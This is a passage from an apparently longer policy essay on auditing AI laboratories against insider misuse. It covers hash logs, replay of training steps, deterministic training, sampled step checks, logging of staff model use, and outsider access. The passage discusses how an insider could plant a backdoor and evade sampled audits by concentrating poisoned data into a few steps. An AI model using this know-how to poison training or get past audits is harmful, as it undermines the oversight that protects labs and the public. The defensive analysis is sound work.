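| Weights and optimiser state at every step | 10 terabytes | 1,000 petabytes |

If a laboratory kept only the hashes, auditors could not test the model as it was at step 40,000, find out when a loyalty first appeared, or restart training from that point. They also could not tell how serious a mismatch was, because a single rounding error and a complete replacement of the weights both produce an unrelated hash.

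A compromise is to keep a hash for every step and the full state only at intervals. To check step 40,050, an auditor would load the state from step 40,000 and repeat 50 steps, comparing the hash after each one. This works only if repeating a step produces exactly the same weights.

### Repeating part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check that companies were not secretly training models that broke agreed rules. At random moments, a chip would pause, save a copy of the weights held in its memory, and store their hash where the chip's owner could not change it. The timing has to be random because the company could otherwise load weights from a permitted model just before each save.

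The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips, ask for the transcript behind each hash, and repeat a few segments of training to check that the transcript was genuine.

Shavit's proposal addresses companies and governments, and it does not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models. But a laboratory could apply the same idea to its own staff by collecting the hashes from every chip. In his worked example, each chip saves its weights about once every ten days. At that rate, a private fine-tune on 64 accelerators for a day would leave about six hashes, with only a 0.2% chance of leaving none. If the employee had not declared the job, those hashes would match no transcript.

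A three-hour job on eight accelerators would have a 90% chance of leaving no hash. More frequent saves would catch more of these jobs, but other chips in the same run might have to wait during each save. An employee who filed her private fine-tune as an ordinary experiment could supply an accurate transcript, so somebody would have to ask why she had run it. If she only queried the approved model, the chips would hold the expected weights, and the hashes would not reveal her misuse.

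Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that require less computation than repeating the training. A model does slightly better on text it has just learned from than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades. If a company claims that it used certain documents between two checkpoints, an auditor can measure both checkpoints' errors on a sample of them. If the later checkpoint shows no sudden improvement, the company probably did not use those documents at that point.

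The researchers also wanted to stop a company from inventing a second, innocent dataset that would explain the same model, so they calculated the order of the training data from the data's own hashes. Changing one character of one document would reorder all the data, and the new order would no longer fit the checkpoints.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and saved it every 1,000 steps. Their new tests would require 1.3% as much computation as the original training if auditors sampled 1% of the data. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs and fake checkpoints they had made by blending real ones.

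But an auditor cannot test for documents that nobody has declared. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the addition. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up less than 0.1%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, because nobody knows the data in advance.

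### Getting the same weights twice

Choi and colleagues tolerate small differences when they repeat a segment, because rounding errors can make honest runs diverge. That tolerance also means small alterations can go undetected. Later researchers have tried to remove the differences.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that three types of Nvidia chip gave different results even with the same software, starting point and settings. They calculated with extra digits and then rounded them away. This usually removes the difference, but if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The trainer records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

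With this method, they exactly reproduced the fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on different chips. If an auditor's run does not match the original, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run to learn which half contains the first mismatch, then repeat the process within that half until they find the disputed step. For 100,000 steps this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge has to rerun only the disputed step. That step would also show investigators which batch of data to examine. However, the auditor must repeat the whole run before the search can begin.

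Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoided the need for rounding notes by making every type of chip do its additions in the same order. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Anyone can repeat any single step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same weights, so many volunteers could share the work of checking the whole run. An undeclared document would change the result of the step that used it, even if it changed the model's behaviour only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the audit does not remove biases in the declared data.

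Training was about five times slower than with standard, well-optimised software on the same six servers, not counting the time spent hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the published run, the researchers' figures imply that training was about 6.7 times slower. The researchers work for Gensyn, which developed the software, and expect to make the hashing much faster. A frontier run that would normally cost $288 million, as in the earlier example, would cost more than $1.4 billion if it took five times as much chip time.

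A laboratory checking its own staff has an easier problem because it can repeat a run on the same type of chip. *DASH* (2026) describes exactly repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, although making training repeatable can cut processing speed by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model repeatable. Although second-hand, this report suggests that a frontier developer could already replay parts of a run. An outsider could do so too if the developer lent them the machines.

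Exact repetition could also let an auditor check customers' saved conversations by putting a saved question to the signed model, with the same instructions and settings, and comparing the answers. A different answer would suggest that the customer had been talking to an altered model or one with a different system prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers got identical outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model in 1,000 runs. This reduced its processing speed by about 61.5% at first and about 34% later. The engineers have also made some reinforcement learning repeatable, which begins to fill a gap that Choi and colleagues left.

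### Checking one step in a hundred

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the computation needed for checking by recording every training step but repeating only a random 1% of them. At each step, their software adds the hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights to a signed, append-only log. It then repeats the sampled steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%.

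In their experiments it caught almost every attempt to use undeclared data, at the amounts that earlier research had found harmful. But they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run. An insider could concentrate her examples in fewer steps, and the chance of repeating at least one of those steps would fall:

| Steps altered | If the software repeats 1% of steps | If it repeats 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
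| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

One step of the Gensyn run used about 4.7 million tokens, enough to hold all 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents eleven times. It is less clear whether a model would learn a lasting backdoor from a single step.

Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the program that signs the log, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines. They hide the program's workings to make altering or imitating it harder, but an engineer who administers those machines would have time to study it. A laboratory would be safer if a different team or a separate piece of hardware held the signing key.

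Focusing an audit on training steps that look suspicious does not always shorten it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning done by another company. The system concentrates on periods when the model's errors or the changes to its weights look unusual. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this shortened audits by 49% and 67% when the trainer had changed how far each step moved the weights. When the trainer had skipped some updates without creating such signs, the audit took 38% longer. An insider who plants a backdoor would want her steps to look ordinary, so a laboratory should probably choose at least some of the steps it checks at random.

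### Recording how staff use models

None of these methods would catch the engineer who asks an unreleased model which shares to buy. The laboratory would need a log of conversations to do that. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, advises readers to assume that a company can't see everything its models do internally unless it says otherwise. It says companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up anything suspicious. A more ambitious system would monitor conversations as they happen and intervene in the most urgent cases. The essay is mainly about models that misbehave, but the same logs would contain the engineer's questions.

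Public evidence of what laboratories log is patchy. Prosecutors have described questions that Alfozan allegedly put to OpenAI's staff AI tool, so someone evidently kept a record of them. That does not show that OpenAI logs the use of every internal model, including the versions researchers run for their own tests. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for the company's records of AI development, but these might not include every question an employee asks. Anthropic accidentally lost logging in the contractor case, which is a reason to test such a system before relying on it.

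A complete log would also be intrusive and dangerous to keep. Employees might ask a model about an illness or how to report a manager. Anyone who could read the whole log would learn about colleagues' secret projects. A laboratory could limit reviewers to conversations that software had flagged, and delete the rest after a year. But in the longest-running NSA case, a short retention period would have destroyed much of the evidence.

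Controls on training jobs also take time. If 1,000 researchers each submitted five jobs a day and a colleague spent two minutes approving each one, the approvals would take 167 hours a day, or the work of about 21 full-time employees. Requiring a second person's approval only for changes to shared datasets and released models would take far less time, but it would leave private fine-tunes unchecked. Banerjee and Aarne worry that this kind of friction will stop companies from adopting many of the measures they recommend.

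### What an outsider could see

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. How much the evaluators or auditor could learn about a dishonest insider depends on what the company lets them examine.

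| Access | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the laboratory has suitable rules and controls | Acts that the laboratory does not know about |
| Logs | Undeclared jobs and suspicious questions to a model | Anything that nobody logged |
| Weights and training data | Some planted behaviours | Private use that left the model unchanged |
| Staff | Colleagues' suspicions | Acts that nobody noticed |

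The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. In some circumstances the Commission can also evaluate the model itself, and the Act mentions access to source code for this purpose. These powers were due to take effect in August 2026. A demand for information might cover internal logs, but officials would need a reason to ask for them. Like the reports that California requires, the Act does not give outsiders a continuous view of what employees do.

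Secrecy is the main objection to giving outsiders more access. To repeat a segment of training, an auditor needs the laboratory's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests repeating the segment on a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The laboratory would first hand over hashes of the files. Later it would load the files onto the cluster, which would check them against the hashes, repeat the training and report only whether everything matched.

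A laboratory could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Proving an entire training run this way is very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for a small image model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the problem by proving only how a finished checkpoint performs. The laboratory commits to a particular model before the auditor chooses the test, then proves the result while keeping the weights secret. The commitment prevents the laboratory from substituting a better-behaved model for the test. But an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger is still unlikely to choose a test that activates it.

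A much simpler measure would protect the log itself. The laboratory could send its latest hash to a regulator every night. An executive who controls the log could still order staff to change an entry from March and recalculate every hash since, so that the chain looked intact. But the rewritten log would not match the regulator's copies from March onwards, which the executive could not change. Each hash would be 32 bytes long and reveal nothing about the laboratory's work.

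The regulator would hold hashes of the log but no independent record of the events it was supposed to cover. The hashes would match even if staff had entered a false description in March or an employee had run a private job that never reached the log. To catch either, someone would have to compare the log with records that the same people did not write, such as the chips' own snapshots or the cloud provider's bill. An embedded evaluator could make that comparison if she could open the records herself. If she had to ask an executive for extracts, the executive could decide what she saw.
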